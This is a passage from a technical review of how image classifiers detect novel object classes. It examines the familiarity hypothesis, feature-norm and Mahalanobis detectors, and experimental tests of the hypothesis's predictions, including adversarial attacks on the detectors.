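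The comparison with class averages is also hard to interpret because known pictures vary around the average, and a dog seen from behind may fall well below it. A shortfall in positive presence features explains a picture's low score, but an unusual known picture could have the same shortfall. The activation counts help because they compare known and novel images directly, although they come from other networks and do not separate object from background.

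The breakdown also shows only which features supplied less than usual, not whether blurring a novel object would raise the score. Dietterich and Guyer blurred known objects to sort the features and, separately, to imitate objects hidden from view, but they did not edit the novel pictures in the breakdown.

### Newer networks

The PASCAL result comes from one classifier and one random split of the classes. More recent measurements cover other networks, but none repeats the full breakdown.

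Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, examined a ResNet-18, another common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. In this network, each feature is an average over a grid of positions in the image. A feature can therefore be low because its pattern covers only a small area or because it matches poorly everywhere. Hassan and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images with close-up photographs of textures. For most features, both the average and the highest value on the grid were greater for the known images, and the gap was consistently larger for the highest value.

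Peak values are larger than averages, so the wider gap is partly due to scale. But using peaks instead of averages also improved the separation between known and novel scores. This suggests that the texture images rarely contained even one spot that matched a familiar pattern well. However, textures are very different from the known classes, and many show no distinct object.

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its 768 features are hard to interpret because each one mixes several patterns. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that converts those features into 7,680 new ones and keeps only the 128 most active for each image. They defined the core features of each ImageNet class as the 5% of new features with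 the highest average activation for that class. Different classes shared almost no core features.

They then tested novel images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The transformer had labelled some of these images as plant pots. Those images activated the core features of "plant pot" less strongly than real plant pots did, and barely activated the core features of an unrelated class, "rosehip". Averages over all classes showed the same pattern on four collections of novel images.

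The images matched the class they were assigned to, as expected, because a classifier picks the class that fits best. The weaker response is more informative. It agrees with the hypothesis and adds detail to the idea that novel objects lack familiar features, because these images had the right features for a known class, but at lower strength.

The balance among those features changed too. On known images, activity was concentrated in a few core features, while on novel images it was spread more evenly. Oh and colleagues based a detector on this difference. For the predicted class, they took the 15% of features with the highest average activation, divided each by their sum, and did the same for the class average. If $P$ is the resulting profile of the image and $Q$ that of the class, the score is

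$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The division removes the overall strength of the response, so an image with all these features at half their usual level would score zero. The detector still reached an average AUROC of 0.928 on far novel images and 0.790 on near ones, so a general weakening cannot be the only change that novel images cause in this network. But the score uses only features that are typical of a known class, so it still measures a departure from the familiar.

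The autoencoder keeps 128 features active for every image. When a novel image activates the core features less, some of the activity may lie in features outside the core, which could respond to the new object itself. Oh and colleagues did not identify what the features represent, so their measurements don't rule this out.

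## Why would training leave novel inputs with weak features?

A classifier never sees a novel class during training, so nothing in its objective directly requires weak features for one. The simplest explanation starts with the images the network does see. Leaving aside any added constants, the logit of class $k$ can be written as

$$\ell_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weights of that class. The training objective penalises any probability below 1 for the correct class, and softmax never quite reaches 1. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that this forces the lengths of both the features and the weights to become large.

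This can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained a network with weight decay, which lowered its feature norms overall, but known images still had larger norms than novel ones. Known and novel images also pass through the same weights, so we need to explain why training strengthens the response to known images more than the response to novel ones.

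### Drift towards a constant guess

Kang and colleagues started from a network's outputs. Suppose a network had to give the same answer to every input. Its best choice would be the answer with the lowest average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training labels $y_i$, which they call the optimal constant solution:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

Kang and colleagues propose that a network's outputs tend to drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. For a classifier, this constant output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%. For a network that predicts a number by minimising squared error, the constant is the average label.

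They tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. For example, a network trained on ImageNet photographs received sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. To measure how much each test set differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The easier the two were to separate, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant solution. The trend appeared with three loss functions, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

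One of these loss functions trains a network to predict an average and a spread. The predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if outputs move towards the constant solution. If outputs had simply shrunk towards zero, the spread would have shrunk too.

The main weakness of these tests for novelty detection is that they mostly use known classes under changed conditions. Two datasets come closest to testing novel classes, with test images from unseen subcategories of known classes. The Amazon result is also hard to interpret, because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and such reviews may have less certain predictions anyway.

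If novel classes do cause the same drift, that would explain why the max logit works. When classes are equally common, the constant solution gives every class the same logit, and in the networks that Dietterich and Guyer trained, the max logit is lowest when all the logits are equal.

### Losing the signal layer by layer

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the way signals pass through a network. Layer $i$ multiplies the incoming representation $\phi_i$ by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds constants $b_i$ and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

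$$\phi_{i+1} = \sigma(W_i \phi_i + b_i).$$

After training, the weights respond strongly to only some directions in the space of possible representations. Training inputs lie mostly along these directions, and unfamiliar inputs less so.

Suppose part of a layer has weights (1, 1, 0) and a constant of 0.5. A training input with the representation (3, 3, 0) produces 6.5. A novel input with the representation (1, 0, 4) is almost as long, but it produces only 1.5 because its largest component has a weight of zero. The constant makes up a third of that output. If the same thing happens in several layers, the constants come to dominate the output.

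To check this account, Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. With more rotation or noise, a smaller share of the representation lay in the directions to which the weights responded most strongly. The signal $W_i\phi_i$ also weakened in the later layers, and it weakened more with depth. They also calculated what the networks would produce if the signal entering a late layer were zero, leaving only the constants. The result closely matched the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends, as did smaller networks with different types of normalisation.

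The default answer depends on the loss function. In another experiment, networks could name one of ten classes or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. One network learned to predict the reward for each choice. Always naming the same class would score −3.5 points on average, so this network's constant solution, the best output that ignores the image, favours abstaining. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the correct class, almost never abstained.

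Under this mechanism, an earlier layer can respond strongly to something new in an input even when the features at the end of the network are weak. In the example above, the novel input has a value of 4 where the training input has 0, but that value has no effect on the next layer.

### A theorem and two exceptions

Kang and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified two-class ReLU network with no bias terms and inputs of limited size, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the network is deeper and wider than it needs to be to fit the data, training pushes each layer towards responding to a single direction. When the representations of novel inputs have almost no component along that layer's direction in at least one layer, the theorem gives an upper bound on the size of the final output.

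Kang and colleagues hypothesize that novel inputs miss this direction because nobody trains the network on such inputs, but the theorem does not prove this. The limit on input size also matters, because doubling an input to this network doubles its output. In the theorem by Hein and colleagues, the top softmax probability approaches 1 as inputs grow without limit.

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to the drift. One involved adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. When they altered handwritten digits this way, the representations became larger throughout the network and the outputs moved away from the constant solution, likely because the alterations align the representation with the network's weights.

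The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces weakened its internal response, as expected, but adding random specks strengthened it and raised the predicted age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the specks gave the network a familiar pattern even though they made the images an unfamiliar type. Both exceptions fit the familiarity hypothesis, which predicts strong features whenever an input contains what the network has learned to respond to.

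### Starting from the same point

Huang and colleagues explain the same pattern through the course of training. Before training, a network with random weights usually gives nearly the same features to every input. Each training step then moves the features of the training images. Because all inputs share the same weights, the step also moves the features of images that are not in the training set. If $E_t(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ at time $t$, its movement is

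$$\frac{dE_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta_t(x, x_m)\, g_m, \qquad \Theta_t(x, x_m) = \frac{\partial E_t(x)}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial E_t(x_m)^\top}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training image $x_m$. The term $\Theta_t$ acts as a measure of similarity between two images, and is large when changing the weights to adjust one image's features also changes the other's. Training therefore moves the features of images that resemble the training data a long way, and leaves those of other images near their starting point.

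Huang and colleagues observed this in a network trained on handwritten digits. At first, the features of digits and of clothing pictures overlapped. The digit features then moved faster and spread out, while the clothing features stayed close to where they began. This also explains why Huang and colleagues could locate the point $F^*$ with random noise, which has so little in common with the training images that its features hardly move. The way norms grew during training in Vaze and colleagues' measurements also agrees with this explanation.

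On this account, a picture of a cat should move along with the dogs, so its features would become strong even though the network never trained on cats. An image's movement is a sum over training images, so an image that resembles several classes may stay near the starting point because it is pulled in directions that cancel. A short distance from $F^*$ therefore does not reliably show that an image is unfamiliar. The account also depends on random starting weights, whereas a pretrained network begins with features that earlier training has already spread apart.

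### The norm as a measure of confidence

Park and colleagues argue that the feature norm is the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network. They build this classifier by replacing each weight with +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. They also measure the norm as the sum of the features, instead of the square root of the sum of their squares.

In the toy classifier from earlier, the dog weights (2, 2, −1, −1) become (1, 1, −1, −1). The dog's features are (3, 3, 0, 0), so its hidden dog logit is 6. This equals the sum of its features, which is their norm, because every active feature has a positive weight for "dog". Park and colleagues prove that the norm and the hidden logit are equal whenever the signs of the correct class's weights match the pattern of active and inactive features, and they argue that training makes them match. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap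 between the norm and the hidden logit shrank during training as the signs came to match.

The feature norm and the max logit stop matching when a picture mixes features from different classes. The dog sitting in a car has features (3, 3, 3, 3), which sum to 12, but both of its hidden logits are 0. Park and colleagues also assume, based on earlier theory, that novel inputs get low confidence. Their argument therefore explains why the norm and the max logit so often agree, but not why either is low for a novel object.

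Their experiments say more about the cause. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of labels:

| Labels | Do norms separate training images from novel ones? | Does the separation carry over to new images of known classes? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classes | yes | yes |
| A separate class for each image | yes | no |
| A separate class for each image and its altered copies | yes | yes |
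| Two classes assigned at random | yes | no |
| The same class for every image | no | no separation to carry over |

The network must therefore learn to tell images apart before its norms become informative, but the classes don't have to be meaningful. A network trained on random labels responded strongly to the particular images it had memorised. A network treated new pictures of dogs as familiar only when its training had grouped related images together.

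The plain norm can also fail. In a network trained on ImageNet, its AUROC was only 0.580, barely better than guessing. Dividing the sum of the features by the number of features above zero raised this to 0.923. Park and colleagues explain that known images leave more features at zero, which the plain norm ignores. This is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that novel images had fewer active features, which held only above the very lowest thresholds, because a novel image can activate many features slightly and few strongly. The corrected score still assumes a particular pattern of norms. *Mahalanobis++* reports that some models do not show this pattern, so such scores may need special training.

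### Training unknowns to have weak features

Weak features can also be produced deliberately. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, noticed that unfamiliar characters often had small feature norms in a network trained on handwritten digits, and set out to exaggerate the difference. They added handwritten letters to the training data as examples of "unknown" inputs. One new loss function trained the network to give every digit class the same probability when it saw a letter. Another, called Objectosphere, added a penalty on feature norms:

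$$\lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert z \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{for a known input} \\ \lVert z \rVert^2 & \text{for an unknown input.} \end{cases}$$

This penalty pushes the norms of digits above a minimum $\xi$ and those of letters towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Dhamija and colleagues then tested the networks on Devanagari characters, which were in neither group.

| Training | Average norm, digits | Average norm, Devanagari | Digits still classified correctly when 1% of Devanagari characters are accepted |
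|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 32.3 | 8% |
| Equal probabilities for letters | 50.1 | 1.5 | 96% |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 97% |

Training the network to give equal probabilities was enough to make the features collapse, although that loss has no term for the norm. Dhamija and colleagues proved that a feature vector of zero minimises this loss in a network without bias terms in its last layer. They added the norm penalty to rule out solutions in which strong features cancel and also give equal logits.

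Training with letters as the unknowns also protected the network against CIFAR photographs, but training with photographs did not protect it against letters, which look much more like digits. The gains were smaller when the known classes were photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and unseen CIFAR-100 categories as the novel ones, Objectosphere raised the share of correct classifications from 23% to 36% at the same 1% error rate.

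Dhamija and colleagues wanted a network that responds strongly only to the known classes, so their method strengthens detection by familiarity. Their results also show that weak features can generalize from the unknowns used in training to classes the network has never seen, at least when the two are similar.

### Is the limit inevitable?

Dietterich and Guyer suspect that deep networks can detect only the kinds of variation that were present in their training data. They draw an analogy with the kittens in Blakemore and Cooper (1970), *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*. Two kittens lived in the dark except for a few hours a day inside a cylinder painted with stripes, vertical for one and horizontal for the other. When someone later shook a vertical rod, one cat ran to play with it and the other ignored it. When the rod was horizontal, only the other cat played with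 it. Blakemore and Cooper found no neurons in the visual cortex of either animal that responded to lines perpendicular to the stripes it had seen.

Later work supports a weaker effect. Tanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex*, report that another group repeated the experiment and found no statistically significant result. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes Induced by Abnormal Visual Input*, review early studies that ranged from a complete loss of the unseen orientation to no effect at all. Hunt and colleagues suggest that differences in method, kittens' ages and neuron sampling may explain some of the conflict.

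Researchers later used optical imaging to map large areas of cortex at once. One group found that the experienced orientation took up about 60% more cortex than usual. Another fitted kittens with goggles that stretched everything they saw in one direction, and found a three- to sixfold increase. In one map from *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* (2015), 69% of the primary visual area responded most strongly to orientations close to the experienced one, leaving 31% for the others. Those nearby orientations made up a quarter of the full range.

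Movement seems to matter too. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* (2009) describes four kittens whose goggles showed them stationary stripes. At first, three had more cortex than usual devoted to the orientation of the stripes, but the fourth had less. In three of the four, any increase later disappeared or reversed. Goggles that let kittens see a moving world in one orientation had a more lasting effect.

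Restricted experience makes the cortex respond more to what it has seen, but doesn't reliably remove its responses to other things. Hunt and colleagues found something similar in simple learning models trained on images filtered to favour horizontal lines. The models developed extra detectors for horizontal lines but kept many for vertical ones. However, a tenth of the training images were unfiltered, so the deprivation was incomplete.

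The analogy is also loose, because kittens already have some orientation-selective neurons before their eyes open, while a network often starts from random weights. Photographs of dogs also contain edges in every orientation, along with many colours and textures. A novel object usually differs from the known classes in how these elements combine, so a network trained on such photographs may well have some features that respond to it.

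None of the proposed mechanisms makes the limit absolute. Training without novel classes gives a network no direct reason to keep information about them, but it doesn't force the network to discard all of it. The theorem by Kang and colleagues covers only two classes, which a single direction can separate. A network with a thousand classes has to preserve many more directions, so a novel object has more chances to produce a response along one of them. However, that response may look like a known class, which would hide the object's novelty.

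## Did the hypothesis's predictions hold?

Dietterich and Guyer drew four predictions from the familiarity hypothesis. In 2022 they tested three: that the max logit would detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis score, that hiding a known object would make it look novel, and that training on extra classes would help. They left others to test the fourth, that small deliberate changes to an image could easily fake familiarity. The first prediction is the most informative, because anyone who thinks of novel objects as outliers would expect a distance score like Mahalanobis to do well. The other three fit several accounts of how detectors work.

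### Max logit against Mahalanobis

This prediction depends on the max logit having separate weights for each class, which the Mahalanobis score does not have. If a detector works by checking for the familiar features of a class, the Mahalanobis score should be less accurate because it also responds to features unrelated to that class.

Dietterich and Guyer compared four scores on five tests. They used a DenseNet for the two CIFAR collections and a ResNet-34 for the other image collections. In each test, the novel classes came from the same collection as the known classes or from a closely related one. The two ImageNet tests used the easy and hard sets of novel classes that Vaze and colleagues chose. The table gives the AUROC and, for tests run on five random splits, the standard deviation.

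| Test | Known / novel classes | Max logit | Max softmax | DICE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 ± 0.035 | 0.878 ± 0.026 | 0.868 ± 0.041 | 0.597 ± 0.042 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 ± 0.033 | 0.726 ± 0.034 | 0.738 ± 0.047 | 0.540 ± 0.049 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 ± 0.029 | 0.784 ± 0.030 | 0.771 ± 0.023 | 0.454 ± 0.070 |
| ImageNet, easy | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
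| ImageNet, hard | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

The Mahalanobis score did much worse in every comparison. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its average performance was slightly worse than guessing. Dietterich and Guyer concluded that the prediction was correct.

The DICE results are a second piece of evidence. DICE keeps only the 10% of classifier weights that contribute most to the logits on training images, which removes every negative weight. It then combines the logits of all classes instead of taking the largest. Its inventors had reported large gains on OOD tests, but Dietterich and Guyer found little or no gain on novel classes. Still, a detector without negative weights scored within 0.05 of the max logit on all five tests, as we would expect if the signal comes mostly from features that count in favour of a class.

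### Scaling the features to unit length

The Mahalanobis score did much better in later work, after a small change. In *Mahalanobis++*, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein traced its failures to an assumption about the shape of the data. The score treats the features of each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around the class average, and it assumes that every class has a cloud of the same shape $\Sigma$. In hundreds of dimensions, the feature norms of class $k$ should then all lie close to

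$$\sqrt{\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all the features. In most of the networks they examined, the norms varied far more than this, both within a class and from one class to another. Images with small norms then tended to get small distances, whether they were known or novel.

For example, suppose the features of a class average 10 in one direction. The standard deviation is 5 in that direction, because norms vary so much, and 1 in every other direction. A picture that activates no features is 10 units from the average, which is two standard deviations, so its squared distance is 4. A picture with a normal response that is 3 units from the average in another direction has a squared distance of 9. The picture with no active features therefore scores as more familiar.

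Müller and Hein saw this effect in a SwinV2, a type of vision transformer, when they multiplied the features of novel images by a constant and left those of known images unchanged. The detector caught all the novel images when they doubled the features, but accepted them all as known when they halved the features or set them to zero.

This suggests another explanation for the plain Mahalanobis score's poor results in 2022. Dietterich and Guyer had found that novel objects tend to lie near the centre of feature space, where that score can fail. Weak features may have caused the poor results after all, though for a different reason from the one Dietterich and Guyer gave.

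The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

The class averages, the covariance matrix and the distance all then use $\hat z$, which keeps only the direction of the feature vector. In the toy classifier, a dog with features (3, 3, 0, 0) and a fainter dog with features (1, 1, 0, 0) therefore become identical.

Müller and Hein compared 16 scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of novel images. The table shows the share of novel images that each of three scores accepted, averaged over the networks, at the threshold that accepted 95% of known images.

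| Novel images | Max logit | Plain Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with unit-length features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three far collections | 40.4% | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Two near collections | 62.0% | 62.5% | 52.9% |
| All five | 49.0% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The average AUROC over all five collections was 0.844 for the max logit, 0.891 for plain Mahalanobis and 0.912 for Mahalanobis with features scaled to unit length. The scaled version was the best of all 16 scores in 30 of the 44 networks.

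The near collections are the fairer test because the prediction was about novel classes. On these, the plain Mahalanobis score and the max logit were about equal, with Mahalanobis doing better in 24 networks and the max logit in 20. With unit-length features, Mahalanobis did better in 42 of the 44.

One of the near collections comes from the hard set that Dietterich and Guyer used. The published averages imply that the max logit accepted about 69% of its novel images, plain Mahalanobis 71% and scaled Mahalanobis 63%. So on the images closest to the original test, the prediction still holds narrowly for plain Mahalanobis but fails for the scaled version. It holds for both versions in the SwinV2, where the max logit accepted 53% of these images, scaled Mahalanobis 62% and plain Mahalanobis 81%.

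Many of the 44 networks had first been trained on a larger collection of images, which may have included some of the "novel" classes. But the result also held in a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet, where the max logit accepted 75% of the near images and scaled Mahalanobis accepted 59%.

### How much depends on the network

Two of the vision transformers had the same design and initial training, and differed only in the learning rate and image distortions their developers used when fine-tuning them for ImageNet. On NINCO, a near collection that researchers had cleaned of known classes, plain Mahalanobis accepted 31% of novel images in the first network and 70% in the second, while max logit accepted 45% and 55%. The change in fine-tuning therefore reversed which method did better. The first network's feature norms varied little, and scaling them made its results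 slightly worse.

The most extreme case was a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method. Its plain Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.529, similar to the values in the 2022 table. Scaling the same features to unit length raised this to 0.892, slightly above the max logit's 0.876. Features can therefore contain information about novelty even when a score computed from them has an AUROC near 0.5. Müller and Hein did not apply their method to the networks that Dietterich and Guyer trained, so we don't know how much of the original gap it would close.

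Other researchers have since adopted the scaling. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) calls it crucial because without it a single direction can dominate the covariance matrix and make the distances unreliable. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses it to find kinds of abnormal tissue that were not in the training data. But making all norms equal may not be the best choice. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) instead adjusts the norms by an amount chosen using only known images, which worked better than fixed forms of scaling in most settings.

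In a broader comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) also found that the best score depends on the network and on how far the novel images are from the known classes. They tested many scores on several small image collections. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margins between classes did best on near images, while scores based on the geometry of feature space became more competitive as the images got farther away. In fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the best scores instead measured how much of a feature vector was left over after reconstructing it from the patterns typical of training images. So a prediction that one score will beat another can hold for the networks of 2022 but not for later ones.

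### Novel photographs with larger norms

Müller and Hein's other finding is harder to fit with the hypothesis. The novel photographs in NINCO often had larger feature norms than ImageNet photographs, in networks with and without earlier training on a bigger collection. Only artificial images, such as random noise or plain colours, tended to have small norms. This explains why the plain Mahalanobis score could miss a black picture. It failed 10 of 17 tests with artificial images for the SwinV2 and 14 for another transformer, while the scaled version passed all 17 for both.

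The result conflicts with the smaller norms that Vaze and colleagues, among others, had measured. Müller and Hein note that Park and colleagues, in one of the main studies of feature norms, relied mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time. Differences in training could explain the conflict, though nobody has shown which difference matters.

The max logit is still useful despite the large norms. Its average AUROC on NINCO was 0.831, so novel photographs usually received lower scores than known ones. A logit also depends on the length of the class's weight vector and on its angle to the features. If the norm is larger but the logit is lower, either the angle is wider or the highest-scoring class has a shorter weight vector. In many current networks, then, a novel photograph produces a response that matches the known classes poorly but is not weak overall.

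This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the whole feature vector shrinks towards zero, but not the refined version, which concerns only the features that normally count in favour of a class. Those features could be weak even if others are strong. They could also be strong but cancel out, as they did for the dog sitting in a car, and that would count against the hypothesis. To find out which happens, someone would have to repeat Dietterich and Guyer's feature-by-feature breakdown in one of these networks.

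The success of scaled Mahalanobis does not refute the narrow reading of the hypothesis either, because that reading explains what lowers the max logit, and a better score does not change the explanation. Dietterich and Guyer also reasoned that the key benefit of the max logit was its separate weights for each class. Scaled Mahalanobis has no such weights and usually does better, so that reasoning was wrong for most of the networks tested.

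The broad reading, that every score built from the features has the same limit, is harder to defend. In the toy network with the extra leaf feature, which has zero weight for both classes, a dog covered in leaves has features (3, 3, 0, 0, 4) and a max logit of 12, the same as an ordinary dog. After scaling, its features are roughly (0.51, 0.51, 0, 0, 0.69), compared with (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0, 0) for the ordinary dog. A distance score can register that difference, which comes entirely from something new in the picture.

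It would also register a dog whose snout is out of view, since (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) scales to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Better results from a distance score could therefore come from unusual features, from missing ones, or from both. Rabinowitz and colleagues have some evidence for both. Their detector uses the features as they are and the features multiplied by the weights of the predicted class, and it got worse when they removed either part.

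### Hiding the object

The second prediction covers cases like the half-hidden dog in the toy example, which the detector flagged as novel. Dietterich and Guyer tested it with the PASCAL photographs in which they had blurred the known objects, treating the blur as an extreme form of occlusion.

Blurring the known objects while leaving the novel pictures alone lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540 (95% confidence interval 0.509 to 0.571). The detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. At any threshold, it would now either miss most of the novel objects or flag most of the blurred known ones.

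The hypothesis also makes a more exact prediction, that a novel object should affect the features much as a blurred known object does. If the effects were identical, the AUROC would be 0.5, and the measured value is not far above that. The difference could be explained by outlines and backgrounds that survived the blur, such as the sky around an aeroplane.

However, rival accounts predict the same drop. A detector that measured uncertainty would also react, because a classifier should be less confident about a blurred object. An outlier detector would react too, because smooth patches in the shape of a dog are rare in photographs. Real occlusion also differs from blur, because a fence or a passer-by in front of a dog adds patterns of its own, some of which may be familiar to the network.

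A sharper test would be to cover equal areas of different parts of the object, such as a dog's snout and its flank. If the snout supplies more of the features that count in favour of "dog", the hypothesis predicts that covering it will cause a larger drop. A detector that reacted only to how strange the patch looks would respond about equally to both.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what the system does with the flagged pictures. If it passes them to a person, an alarm about a barely visible dog may be welcome. If it collects them to learn new classes, the collection will fill up with pictures of half-hidden dogs.

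### Training on extra classes

The third prediction was that a network would detect novelty better if it also trained on classes outside its task. A classifier that only has to tell dogs from cars can rely on fur, which is why the toy version accepted a cat. If it must also distinguish dogs from wolves and foxes, it needs finer features, and a new animal is less likely to activate all of them.

Dietterich and Guyer chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel, which left 80 as auxiliary classes. They trained one DenseNet on only the known classes and another on the known and auxiliary classes. For both, they took the max logit over only the ten known classes. Adding the auxiliary classes raised the average AUROC over five random choices of classes from 0.757 to 0.886. The standard deviations were 0.033 and 0.036, so the gain was several times larger than the variation between splits.

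With 90 classes, many features became more selective, as expected. Five of the 384 were active on at most 2% of the known test images, and no feature had come near that level with ten classes. But 20 features were active on at least 70% of the images, and Dietterich and Guyer could not say how the classifier used them. The average activation on known images also rose, from 0.34 to 0.51. Novel images still activated fewer features than known images did, as the hypothesis requires.

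The extra training data could also explain the gain. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the second network trained on 45,000 images instead of 5,000. More data usually makes a better classifier, and Vaze and colleagues had shown that better classifiers tend to be better at detecting novel classes. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes improving a classifier's accuracy on known classes as a simple way to improve its handling of unknown ones. This explanation is compatible with the hypothesis, since finer features would help with both classification and novelty detection. But the result gives little support to the hypothesis in particular, because almost any account of novelty detection would predict that more training data helps.

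The auxiliary classes may also have served as negative examples for the known classes. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five related ones, such as five kinds of flower. With 80 auxiliary classes chosen at random, the chance that a given novel class had no relative among them is about one in a thousand, so the second network had nearly always trained on close relatives of the novel classes. Dhamija and colleagues found that the benefit of negative examples depends on how similar they are to the novel classes. The gain on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably larger than we should expect for a novel class that resembles nothing in the auxiliary data.

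If this second explanation were sufficient on its own, a tulip could have strong features and still get a low score, because those features mainly raised the logit for "rose", an auxiliary class whose logit the detector ignores. But novel images had fewer active features than known ones even after auxiliary training, which is evidence against this as the main cause. A better test would be to train a third network on the same 45,000 pictures with all the auxiliary classes merged into one class called "other". That network would be trained on the same counterexamples but would be less likely to learn fine distinctions between them. Dietterich and Guyer compared only the two configurations.

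They also measured the Mahalanobis score in the second network. It rose by only 0.048, from 0.540 to 0.588, while the max logit rose by 0.129. They took this as a sign that even the richer features represented novel images poorly. Given Müller and Hein's results, the features may instead have improved while the unscaled distance made poor use of them.

### Faking familiarity

The fourth prediction concerns adversarial changes to an image. Dietterich and Guyer expected it to be "very easy" for an attacker to hide a novel object by raising the logit of at least one class. They thought a false alarm would be harder to create, because the attacker would have to lower the logits of every class that might otherwise have the highest logit.

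Enevoldsen and colleagues tested both in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. They used a small network from Vaze and colleagues, with 20 known and 180 novel TinyImageNet classes, and gave the attacker full access to the network's parameters. Before any attack, the max logit had an AUROC of 0.83.

Dietterich and Guyer found that raising the score was indeed easy. When they altered every image to look more familiar, the median max logit rose above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but when they made every image look less familiar, they could not push the median below the 1st percentile. One possible reason is that logits average close to zero in networks like theirs, so the largest logit can't fall much below zero, but there is no similar limit on how far it can rise.

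The effect on detection was the reverse. For changes of the same size, lowering the scores of all images reduced the AUROC more than raising them did. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that raising scores affected known and novel images alike, so their order mostly stayed the same, whereas lowering scores affected known images more. For example, if a known image scores 12 and a novel one scores 4, adding 10 to both keeps the known image ahead, but lowering both to about 2 makes them impossible to tell apart.

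The hypothesis could explain this, because a picture of a known object has many familiar features for an attacker to remove, while a picture of a novel object has few. Enevoldsen and colleagues did not look at individual features, so this explanation remains a guess.

The result changed again when the attacker knew which pictures were novel. Enevoldsen and colleagues either raised the scores of only the novel pictures or lowered the scores of only the known ones. Raising the novel pictures' scores did more damage. The table shows the AUROC after attacks that changed each picture in one step or in many small steps.

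| Attack | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of novel images only | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Lower the scores of known images only | 0.34 | 0.06 |

An AUROC of 0.01 means the detector ranked nearly every novel picture as more familiar than nearly every known one. This is the more realistic danger, because someone who wants to hide a novel object usually knows it is novel and has no reason to alter other people's pictures.

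The prediction held when the attacker knew which images to alter. But the experiment covered only one network and one dataset. Adversarial changes also mislead deep networks in many other tasks, and earlier studies had already shown that OpenMax was vulnerable to them. A detector that responded to novelty itself might be just as easy to fool, so the success of these attacks is weak evidence about what the max logit measures.

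Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried to turn the attacks into a detector. ODIN, which Dietterich and Guyer had classed as familiarity-based, relies on known and novel images responding differently to small changes in their pixels. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore used the change in an image's max logit under attack as a novelty score. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.81, slightly below that of the max logit itself. Among images with the same original max logit, the change was almost identical for known and novel ones, so it added little information to the familiarity score.

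## Do networks ever respond strongly to what is new?

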